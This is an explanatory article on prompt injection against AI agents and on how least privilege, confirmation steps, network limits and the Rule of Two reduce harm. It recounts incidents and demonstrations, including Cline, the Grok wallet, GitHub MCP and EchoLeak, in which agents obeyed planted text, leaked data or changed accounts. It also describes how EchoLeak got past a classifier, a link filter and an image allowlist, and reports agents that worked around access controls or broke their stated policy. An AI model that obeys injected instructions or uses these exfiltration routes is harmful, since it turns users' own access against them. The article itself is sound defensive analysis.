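# How deployment settings affect exposure to prompt injection, and how far least privilege and confirmation steps reduce the risk

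## What prompt injection is and what a deployment's settings control

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. Developers usually assemble the prompt from several sources, such as their own instructions, a user's question and a web page the question is about. An attacker who can write into any of these can try to steer the model's output. The name dates from 2022, when the software developer Simon Willison popularised it and compared the problem with SQL injection, an old attack on databases.

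In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who tries to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in something the model will later read, and may have no access to the system. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may treat that line as an order. The indirect form is harder for ordinary users to guard against because, like the recruiter, they can trigger it without doing anything unusual.

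How much harm a prompt injection causes depends largely on the deployment, meaning the model and its tools, credentials, data sources, network access and approval rules. An injection can make a model that only writes summaries produce a bad one, but it can do much more harm if the model can also send email or move money.

### The agent loop

Many deployments are now agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools and acting on the results; a tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading mail, running a command or sending money. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

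1. The user makes a request. The agent program, which is the ordinary software around the model, combines it with the developer's instructions and a list of available tools to form the prompt.
2. The prompt goes to the model as a sequence of tokens, numbers that stand for words or parts of words.
3. The model produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for example to open a file.
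4. If the model has requested a tool call, the program runs the tool and appends the result to the prompt.
5. The longer prompt goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an answer for the user.

Planted text usually enters at step 4. In its public explainer on prompt injections, OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an agent to answer overnight emails, one of which comes from an attacker. The program fetches that email and appends it to the prompt like any other, so at the next step the model works from a prompt that the attacker partly wrote. If the attack succeeds, the agent searches the mailbox for bank statements and sends them to the attacker, using access the user gave it for a different purpose.

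Hostile text can also enter through the descriptions of outside tools. Many agents connect to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and each tool's description goes into the prompt at step 1. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that these descriptions are instructions from outside and that an agent needs them to use the tools at all. In a December 2025 post on its Atlas browser, OpenAI listed attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums and arbitrary web pages among the places where a browser agent might encounter injected instructions. A single request may involve hundreds of tool calls, and Codex includes the history of earlier requests in the prompt for later ones, so a hostile message that arrived during one task may still be in the prompt during the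 next.

The model can only request a tool call, which the program around it then runs or blocks. Most of a deployment's protective settings act at this point, between steps 3 and 4.

### Why nobody can yet remove the weakness

Prompt injection looks much like an older database problem called SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, the attacker types a fragment of SQL into an input such as a web form. If the program pastes that fragment directly into its query, the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the structure of the query first and supplying the user's input separately, so that the database can never read the input as a command.

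That cure depends on a formal grammar. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a database can separate code from data because a parser tells them apart, whereas natural language has no such dividing line and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C makes the same point by describing how a language model works. It only ever predicts a likely "next token" from everything in the prompt, whoever wrote it.

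Developers do label the parts of a prompt. Codex, for example, gives each item a role, and the roles rank system and developer messages above the user's. The model usually follows these labels, but nothing forces it to. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* that language models lack an explicit separation between instructions and data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* cites measurements in which neither prompting nor further training reliably produced one.

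Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the difficulty into a theorem. Suppose an observer sees only the model's internal representation of some text and must guess whether it came from a trusted source, with even odds beforehand. The lowest error rate any method can reach is

P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart trusted and untrusted text lie in that representation. It is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. A distance of 0.98, for instance, leaves an error of 1%. At the model's input some overlap is certain, because a word such as "write" has the same vector (the list of numbers that represents it) whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. Deeper in the network, where the vectors also reflect context, Pant and colleagues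 assume the overlap and do not prove it. So the theorem rests on a plausible premise, and it rules out a guarantee without showing how often attacks succeed. It also exempts systems in which something outside the model authorises the tool calls.

Some researchers are trying to change the architecture itself. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the vectors of data tokens, so that the same word has one representation as an instruction and another as data. This removes the simplest kind of overlap between the two, so the weakness may not be permanent. But the rotated data still pass through the same network, and the rotation alone does not stop the network from acting on commands in the data.

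Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's August figures for its GPT-5.6 Sol model, which were about 0.05% for direct attacks written by an automated attacker and an average of 3.77% for instructions hidden in content that agents processed. At the second rate, twenty independent attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of at least one success, though real attempts are not independent. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that if a gatekeeper correctly refuses 99% of the time, an attacker can search for the remaining 1%, and that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce a rule. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI considers prompt injection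 "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### The confused deputy

The NCSC post proposes comparing prompt injection to the confused deputy problem instead of SQL injection. A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges induces to use its privileges on their behalf. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

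Tymshare's customers ran a compiler, a program that translates code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the company let it write there. The billing records were in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file as the destination, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

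Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own permission, and no way to specify which one it was using. He adds that the code for writing the output was correct until the company granted the extra permission. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would use that one for debugging output and its own for the statistics.

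David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". A conventional program can keep its two authorities apart once its programmers give it the means, but a model combines the user's request and the stranger's email in one prediction. Designers should therefore assume that some attacks will work, and try to reduce their likelihood or impact. On this argument, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. An actual attack may do less, since the attacker still has to get the model to carry out the plan, but the deployer sets the upper limit. Part of Hardy's remedy still applies, because the software around the model can hold the authority and release only what a given task needs, even if the model cannot tell whose wishes it is serving.

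### What the deployer controls

There are two ways to reduce the risk. One is to make the model less likely to obey planted text, through training, marking outside content as data, or using detectors that look for attacks. The other is to limit what happens if it obeys. In a March 2026 post on designing agents to resist prompt injection, OpenAI wrote that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories. Filtering inputs cannot stop all such attacks, and the company concluded that the design must constrain the impact "even if some attacks succeed". Deployment settings mostly limit the impact, but they also help a little with prevention, since an agent that never reads mail from strangers cannot obey instructions in it.

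An assistant that handles email shows what each setting decides:

| Setting | What it decides | A cautious choice for an email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which functions the agent can call | Read and draft messages, but not delete them |
| Credentials | Whose authority a call carries, and how far it reaches | A login for one mailbox |
| Data sources | Whose text can enter the prompt | Mail from colleagues only |
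| Network access | Which outside addresses the agent can contact | The mail server and nothing else |
| Output handling | What becomes of text that leaves the model | Show links as plain text and load no remote images |
| Approval rules | Which actions wait for permission | Hold each outgoing message for the user |
| Logging | What record remains afterwards | Keep prompts, tool calls and refusals |

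Logging lets someone notice and trace an attack, but it does not prevent one by itself. The settings can also cover less than a reader would expect from their names. Bolin describes a sandbox in Codex that restricts file and network access for the agent's built-in command tool. Tools that a user connects through MCP run outside the sandbox and must enforce their own limits. Codex also describes the sandbox in the prompt, which helps the model plan, but the sandbox itself enforces the restrictions.

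Several rows of the table are based on the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: every program and every user should have only the access the job requires. For agents, the hard part is knowing what the job is. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks a browser agent to post a comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs only to open that page and write in the comment box. If the developer then asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change, and by then untrusted text from the page is already in the prompt. A phone app's maker can choose its permissions once because the app does a fixed set of things, but an agent's deployer often has to set permissions before knowing the task and is tempted to cover every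 task anyone might bring.

A confirmation step requires a person to approve an action before it runs. The idea is as old as least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that introduces human judgment before access to an object. A confirmation step depends on the person reading the request, but people tend to stop reading after seeing many requests, which is called approval fatigue. Some deployments instead use automated approval, in which a second model or a classifier allows or blocks each action.

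Output filtering checks or restricts the model's output before a program displays it, sends it or passes it on. Data-flow control goes further: it tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that untrusted data has influenced but should not have. For example, an agent might be allowed to read a stranger's email but not to take a payment address from it.

None of these settings helps much when the answer itself does the harm. The CV-scoring tool can recommend the wrong candidate even if it has no network access and can't call other tools. Permitted actions can also do damage. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a June 2026 conference talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). Fogel said that in some attacks a list of pre-approved commands had made the attacker's work easier,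 because the agent already had permission for every command the attack needed. Fogel still urged defenders to concentrate on limiting what an injected agent can do.

### How researchers score a protection

A protection can reduce the attack success rate to zero by stopping the agent from doing anything. Researchers therefore also report task completion, the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent finishes. The drop in task completion measures how much the protection reduces the agent's usefulness.

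*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, records both. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email and calendar, a Slack chat system, a travel agency and a bank. Each test pairs a user task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to another account, and places the attacker's instruction in data that the agent will read while doing the task. The first version had 97 user tasks. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in its setting gave 629 cases. The workspace, for example, had 40 tasks and 6 goals, which made 240 pairs.

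After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes to see whether the agent did the user's task and, separately, whether it carried out the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too. They report the attack success rate, along with task completion rates with and without an attack. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran it on 13 models from six providers.

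The benchmark's scores can understate the risk. One attacker goal in the travel setting requires the agent both to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and to email out the user's personal details. In the 2024 tests the agent often did one of the two, and the benchmark recorded a success rate of 0%, although either act alone would have harmed a real user. The choice of attacks is a larger problem. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack, so a low score against a fixed set of planted messages is weak evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who studies it and adapts.

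## How configuration mistakes turn injected text into harm

Planted text does harm only if four things happen. The agent has to read it, the model has to follow it, the action the attacker wants has to be available, and nothing may stop that action before it takes effect. The chance that one hostile message does harm is therefore a product:

P(harm) = P(agent reads it) × P(model follows it, once read) × P(action is available, once the model follows) × P(nothing stops it, once the agent tries)

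Each factor is conditional on the earlier ones, so the four need not be independent. If any factor is zero, so is the product. Training lowers the second factor, but nobody can yet bring it to zero. Settings can bring some of the others to zero. For example, an agent without a payment tool cannot make payments. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses a shorter version of this reasoning, in which an attacker needs a "source", meaning a way to influence the system, and a "sink", meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

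### A worked example

Suppose a firm is choosing between two email assistants that run on the same model. The full-access assistant can read, send and delete mail, open the firm's files and make payments. The draft-only assistant can read mail and write replies, but only the user can send them.

Attackers send each assistant 500 hostile messages a year. A spam filter removes 400 of them, and the model follows 2% of the remaining 100, or about two a year. Attackers write 40% of the hostile messages to steal private data, 30% to make a payment and 30% to mislead the user with a false summary. A theft costs $50,000 if it includes files and $20,000 if it includes only mail. A fraudulent payment costs $20,000 and a false summary costs $500. The draft-only assistant can leak mail only if the user sends a bad draft without reading it, which happens one time in ten.

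| Attacker's aim | Times obeyed per year | Yearly loss, full access | Yearly loss, draft only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal private data | 0.8 | $40,000 | $1,600 |
| Make a payment | 0.6 | $12,000 | $0 |
| Mislead the user | 0.6 | $300 | $300 |
| Total | 2.0 | $52,300 | $1,900 |

The two assistants are equally easy to fool, but the full-access assistant loses about 27 times as much as the draft-only one. A model ten times better at resisting injection would cut the full-access loss to $5,230, which is still more than the draft-only assistant loses with the weaker model. Real attackers would adapt, and if all of them switched to stealing mail through drafts, the draft-only assistant would lose $4,000 a year. The table also leaves out the work of sending mail and paying bills, which someone at the firm now has to do.

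OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. For the full-access assistant that is an emptied account, and for the draft-only one it is a draft on a screen. OpenAI adds that approving the outgoing message does not undo the agent's earlier access to sensitive data, which may still get out by another permitted route.

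### The common mistakes

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025) sorts the causes of this kind of damage into excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. Its main example is a mailbox assistant that only needs to summarise mail, but whose developer chose a plugin that can also send it. Any one of three changes would stop the assistant from forwarding the user's mail to an attacker: a plugin that can only read mail, a login with read-only scope, or a rule that the user sends every message by hand.

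When an agent has tools its task does not need, often nobody decided to grant them. In OWASP's examples, a developer who wants an agent to read documents installs an extension that can also modify and delete them, or tries out a plugin during development and never removes it. OpenAI points out that an update may add a write action to a read-only connector. An unneeded tool does no harm until the agent calls it, but injected text can make the agent do so. Open-ended tools are the extreme case. An agent that has to save a file needs only a tool that writes files, and if its developer gives it a shell instead, an attacker can use the shell to run any other command.

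**A single broad credential can give an agent more access than its job requires.** When a tool contacts another system, that system allows whatever the tool's credential permits. OWASP describes a database-reading tool whose login can also change and delete records, and a tool meant for one user's documents whose login covers everyone's. In both cases, the other system has no way to detect that the agent's job requires less access. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) cites a real attack on GitHub in which an agent's token for reading public projects also gave access to private ones. Long-lived credentials also make recovery harder, because stopping the agent does not cancel a token it already holds.

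**Logins left open.** A browser agent that works in the user's own browser inherits the sessions open there. A bank's website treats the agent's clicks as the customer's. An agent asked to compare hotel prices may therefore be able to access the user's email and bank account, although nobody meant to grant that access. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests running a web research agent in a restricted browser with no session data loaded. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, OpenAI likewise advises users to prefer logged-out mode where possible and to give specific instructions instead of broad permission to act on their email.

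Unrestricted network access lets an attacker send stolen data out through almost any web request, because the requested address can itself contain the data. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a coding agent needs limits on both files and network. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out secret keys, and without file limits, it could break out of its sandbox and regain network access. A list of approved sites helps only if an attacker can't collect data at any of them. Willison's running notes, *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describe products from Anthropic, Google and Salesforce whose lists included sites where an attacker could.

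**Some programs display or forward an agent's output unchecked.** An agent with no network access of its own can still leak data if the program that displays its answer loads images from the web. The user's machine then requests an image from an address that contains the data, without the user clicking anything. The draft-only assistant would have this flaw if its draft window loaded remote images. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a similar flaw in May 2026, through messages it sent to the user's own inbox. Forwarding output unchecked is also risky because a program may run it as a command, or another agent may read it as an instruction.

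One configuration mistake is to let an agent take irreversible actions without confirmation. OWASP gives the example of a tool that deletes a user's documents without asking. Limits on amounts and recipients do not replace a confirmation step. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent finds that a software subscription is about to lapse and renews it. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but the renewal commits the firm to a contract that nobody asked for. OWASP recommends building the approval step into the tool that performs the action, or into the system behind it, so that the model cannot skip it. OpenAI recommends that the approval request show the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, because an approver learns very little from the name of a familiar service.

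One configuration mistake is to write a limit only in the prompt. Telling an agent never to pay new recipients lowers the chance that it will, but the payment tool still lets it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and recommends against it wherever software could enforce the same rule. It accepts softer methods for rules too vague to check in code, such as a rule against flattering the user. Limits written only in the prompt can also fail without an attacker, because an agent that encounters a missing file or an error page sometimes works around access controls to finish its task.

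*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden calls in more than 98% of the episodes designed to test it when the policy was not in its prompt, since it had no way of knowing the rules. With the policy in its prompt, it still made them in 14.8% of episodes of familiar kinds and 13.2% of unfamiliar ones. This second result is more informative because the model had the rules and still broke them. Having a separate, untrained guard model check each call left a similar error rate, between 10% and 17%.

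### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A deployer with dozens of tools can't easily check every possible misuse, but two rules of thumb let them look only for dangerous combinations.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can then plant an instruction that makes the agent fetch the data and send it out. A single tool can have all three. An email tool, for example, can read private messages, receive text from anyone who knows the address and send replies. Willison was particularly worried about MCP, because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. Vendors can fix their own products, and had usually done so by blocking the route by which data could be sent out, but they can't guarantee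 the safety of combinations that users assemble themselves.

Willison concludes that such users must avoid the combination altogether. He has little faith in products claiming to detect 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security. In later notes he argues that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest part to remove, since an agent is not much use without its private data or the outside content it reads. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting outgoing requests, but planted text can still distort the answer.

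Meta published its Rule of Two in October 2025 and credited Willison's idea as one source. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a bank balance, so the rule covers sabotage and fraud as well as theft. If a task needs all three properties, Meta wants a person or another reliable check to supervise the agent. A session is one continuous context, and a new session starts without the old text. An agent can also switch which properties it has within a session if the switch blocks the attack. For example, it might browse the open web without access to private data,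 then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

Meta gives three ways for an email agent to follow the rule. It can read mail only from trusted senders (keeping properties B and C), work in a test environment with no sensitive data (keeping A and C), or read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (keeping A and B). The draft-only assistant in the worked example takes the third approach. The full-access assistant has all three properties, so it breaks the rule.

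Willison welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) because his trifecta covered only data theft. But he soon objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as safe, when it can cause harm even if no private data is involved. One example is an agent that reads public web pages and can delete files. A defender could reply that files worth protecting are a "sensitive system", so the agent also has property B. That reply works, but whether the rule treats the agent as safe then depends on how broadly the designer reads B. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. It warns that a compliant design can still fail, for example if a user confirms a warning blindly, and that the rule does not address lesser harms such as misinformation in the answer.

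### Why checking each agent alone is not enough

Components that look harmless individually can also form dangerous combinations. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) discusses a failure pattern reported by Snyk Labs, a security research group. An agent connects to one MCP server that fetches web pages and another that converts files to text. Planted text on a page leads the agent to read a local file with one server and send its contents out with the other. Each call is valid by itself, and no consent boundary separates the two. The user's request to summarise a page should never have led the agent to read the file or send its contents.

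The problem grows when several agents share a job, because the dangerous properties can be spread across agents that pass text to one another. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that a permission review should cover what an agent could bring about together with the agents it can influence. Parisel treats every channel between two agents as two-way, because even an agent that only receives orders sends back a reply, which may contain planted text.

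Alhindi turned a similar idea into a check and tested it on a working system, a team of agents that handles accounts payable for a small firm. A coordinator takes the user's request, an email agent reads suppliers' messages, an invoice agent compares invoices with the firm's records, an approval agent approves payments and a payment agent makes them. Every agent except the email agent can also write to the ledger, a shared record of who did what. The team runs on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with mathematical proofs of its main security properties. Agents can use a tool or contact another agent only through a capability, the unforgeable token that Hardy recommended.

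The check uses three labels for tool functions, which correspond roughly to Meta's A, B and C. U marks a function whose results may contain untrusted text, P marks one that reveals private data, and C marks one that can alter something or send information out. Then the check proceeds as follows:

1. For each agent *a*, list the functions it can call, F(*a*).
2. Draw an arrow from agent *x* to agent *y* if *x* can pass text to *y*, either directly or by writing to a tool that *y* reads.
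3. Start from the agents that hold a U function and follow the arrows. The agents on the way, including the starting ones, form the set R(U).
4. Do the same from the agents that hold a P function, to get R(P).

The team breaks the Rule of Two if

∃ *a* ∈ R(U) ∩ R(P) such that F(*a*) carries C.

At least one agent can receive both untrusted text and private data, and can also change something or send something out.

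| Agent | Own access | How email text reaches it | As part of the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Inbox (U) | Reads it directly | Keeps the rule |
| Invoice | Records (P), ledger (C) | From the email agent | Breaks it |
| Coordinator | Bank status (P), list of payees, ledger and control of other agents (C) | From the invoice agent | Breaks it |
| Approval | Records (P), approvals and ledger (C) | Through the ledger | Breaks it |
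| Payment | Bank status (P), payments and ledger (C) | Through the ledger | Breaks it |

Every agent satisfies the rule when checked alone, because none has all three labels. In the team, four of the five break it, and the email agent passes only because it can't change anything.

The hard part of checking the graph is knowing that no arrow is missing, because in most deployments the permissions are scattered across tokens, network rules and program code. Here the check uses the same specification that the kernel enforces, so an agent cannot use a path that the graph lacks. However, the designer has to fix the team's structure in advance, which rules out agents that create other agents as they work. The check also has the same gap that Willison found in Meta's rule, since it would pass an agent that can receive untrusted text and change state, as long as no private data reaches it.

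To test whether the path mattered in practice, Alhindi sent the team a hostile email that appeared to come from a real supplier. It contained a genuine invoice and planted text meant to get the supplier's bank account changed. The mailbox also held two honest invoices. Alhindi ran the original team 40 times, then a fixed team 40 times. In the fixed team, a parser, which is an ordinary program with no language model, replaced the email agent. The parser passes on only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier.

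| Outcome | Original team | Team with parser |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text reached the coordinator | 23 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| A supplier's account changed | 7 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Payment to the attacker | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

In one of the seven runs, the coordinator also replaced the two honest suppliers' accounts. No money went to the wrong account during the test, because the approvals had used the account on file before the change, but the next payment would have gone to the new account.

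A gap of seven to none would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if the teams were equally vulnerable. The zero is also expected from the design, since the planted text never gets past the parser. But the parser has to be strict, because a supplier field that accepted any text would let the planted text through. A parser also works only where the job needs a few fixed fields. A team that summarises customers' letters has to read the letters themselves, so its designer would have to take private data or the power to act away from the agents that read them, or cut the links between those agents and the rest of the team.

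The graph shows where planted text can go, but not how likely an agent is to act on it. It flagged both the payment agent and the coordinator, but in 40 runs only the coordinator did what the attacker wanted, and it did so in 7 of the 23 runs in which the text reached it. These results come from one team, one email and one old model, gpt-4o-mini. With only 40 runs, the true success rate per run for that set-up could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 32%. The graph would look the same with a newer model, which might obey far less often, or with a better-written email, which might succeed far more often.

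The graph also doesn't show whether an agent will misuse a function it is supposed to have. A capability determines which function an agent may call, but not the content of the call. In Alhindi's separate runs on AgentDojo, every attack that still succeeded under tight permissions used only functions that the user's task required. The approval agent in the repaired team can still approve a false invoice if the attacker fills in the four fields convincingly.

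## Incidents and usage data from real deployments

Many of the publicly known prompt injections against real products are demonstrations, in which security researchers attack their own accounts and report the flaw to the vendor. In the first half of 2026, however, attackers exploited AI systems in three cases with real victims. In one they tampered with a software release, in another they drained a cryptocurrency wallet, and in the third they took over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts. A stricter setting would have prevented or reduced the harm in all three cases and in two demonstrations from 2025.

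| Case | Kind | Known harm | Setting that would have limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, January–February 2026 | Attack | About 4,000 downloads of a tampered package | No shell for an agent that reads strangers' messages |
| Grok's Bankr wallet, May 2026 | Attack | $150,000–$200,000 taken, about 80% returned | Approved recipients only, or a spending limit |
| Instagram account recovery, April–May 2026 | Attack, but arguably not prompt injection | 20,225 people affected | A working check on the email address, outside the model |
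| GitHub MCP server, May 2025 | Demonstration | None | Access to one repository at a time |
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Demonstration | None known | No outside email in the prompt, or no automatic image loading |

### Attacks with confirmed victims

Cline makes a coding agent that developers can install from npm, a public registry of software packages. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company set up a second agent, running on Claude, in December 2025 to sort the bug reports on its GitHub page. Any GitHub user could file a report, and the agent could run shell commands, so a stranger could put instructions in a report's title and have the agent run the stranger's code.

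Cline had kept the agent's other permissions narrow, so the agent could read the company's source code but not change it. But the agent shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the automated job that built new releases each night. An attacker who controlled the agent could tamper with files that the nightly job would later load, and that job had the credentials to publish Cline's software. Reviewing the agent's own permissions would not have revealed this path, just as checking each agent alone did not reveal the problem in Alhindi's accounts-payable team.

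Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act on the report until he published it on 9 February. It then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. On 17 February someone used that token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. The tampered version stayed up for about eight hours and, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), was downloaded about 4,000 times.

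*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) traces the theft of the token to 28 January, twelve days before Khan went public. The attacker had probably found the tests Khan ran in a public copy of the project. Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter, because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the rest of the package was unchanged. The attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware.

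Cline has since stopped using AI to sort bug reports. It says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell access. It also removed caches from the jobs that handle publishing credentials and stopped using long-lived npm tokens. The original setup gave the agent no permission to push code, which may have helped protect the source repository, where Cline's audit found no unauthorised changes.

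Bankr is a service that lets people send cryptocurrency by writing messages on the social network X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including that of Grok, xAI's chatbot. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the theft from Grok's wallet using posts on X, since the attacker's own message had been deleted. The attacker first gave the wallet a membership token that expanded the transfers it could make, then posted a coded message, which Grok decoded in a public reply. The decoded text was a payment instruction addressed to Bankr's agent, which carried it out and sent the attacker 3 billion units of a token called DRB.

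Grok decoded a puzzle for a user, as chatbots often do. Bankr's agent then made the costly mistake of treating Grok's output as an order from the wallet's owner. An earlier version of the agent had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this, but the developers dropped that block when they rewrote the agent. Bankr has since added a stronger one. A list of approved recipients or a cap on each transfer would have helped even without a block, because neither depends on who wrote the instruction.

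Bankr also gave account owners optional controls, including a switch that disables payments triggered by replies on X. These only help if someone turns them on, and Bankr's founder said the wallet had no administrator at xAI, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. About 80% of the money was returned, but a group representing the token's community said the attacker offered to return it only after they had identified him, so other victims could not count on a similar recovery.

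The Instagram case is the largest of the three and the hardest to classify. In March 2026 Meta announced that its AI support assistant would be able to reset passwords and do other account maintenance. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that hackers said they had asked the assistant to change the email address on other people's accounts. Accounts taken over around that time included those of the Obama White House and the retailer Sephora. Meta reported in its filing with the Office of the Maine Attorney General that 20,225 people were affected. The breach began on 17 April, and Meta discovered it on 31 May.

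TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that the tool "functioned as intended". Meta blamed a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the email address belonged to the account. Because the assistant could reset passwords, account security depended on that check outside the model. If Meta is right, a model that resisted every prompt injection would still have sent out the reset links. The case is closer to Hardy's compiler, which used its own authority on behalf of someone who should not have had it.

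Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) says the company has secured all the accounts. Two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, limited the damage. Security Boulevard's *Meta AI Support Data Breach Affects Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (2026) reports that the attackers could hijack only accounts without it. A reset link was not enough to get into a protected account because the attacker still lacked the second proof. This is a rare case in which the same attack was used against accounts with and without a particular protection, although the protection was part of the account, not the AI system.

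### Demonstrations by researchers

GitHub's MCP server connects an agent to a user's GitHub account, which can hold public and private software repositories. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test attack on an agent with access to both kinds. The researchers created a test account and planted instructions in a bug report on its public repository, where anyone may post. When they asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4 to look at the open reports, it read the planted text, collected information from the private repositories and published it in the public one. The leaked details included the user's salary and plans to move abroad.

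Every tool worked as designed, and Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem alone. It mainly advised giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs. It also proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule its own product can enforce. The desktop program in the demonstration asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that developers who check each action can avoid the attack, but the researchers suspected that many choose "always allow".

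GitHub's changes came in stages. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began to block tool calls that would expose passwords or access keys in public repositories. It warned that this would not stop leaks of other data, so the salary and the travel plans would still have got out. In December, GitHub (2025) added three more protections:

- The server now removes hidden text from bug reports and code submissions by default. A planted instruction in plain view still gets through.
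- An optional lockdown mode withholds text written by people who lack permission to change a public repository. This would have blocked the attack, because the attacker was an outsider.
- Users can choose individual tools. Someone who needs two particular tools no longer has to load 27. GitHub promotes this mainly as a way to save space in the prompt, but an agent with no tool for writing to a public repository could not have published the data there.

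The strongest of these defenses against this attack is off by default. GitHub has a reason to leave it off, since a project that invites bug reports from the public often wants its agent to read them.

The security company Aim Security found a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Copilot could read an employee's email and any file the employee could open. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider could use this access by sending the employee one email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot might retrieve that email along with internal documents. Text planted in the email made Copilot put confidential data into the address of an image in its answer, and the employee's program leaked the data by automatically loading the image.

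Microsoft already had three safeguards: a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list of sites from which images could load. The researchers got past the classifier by wording the email like ordinary business mail, past the filter by using a link format it missed, and past the list by sending the request through an approved Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses. Blocking all remote images would have closed the automatic route, although a user could still have clicked on a link.

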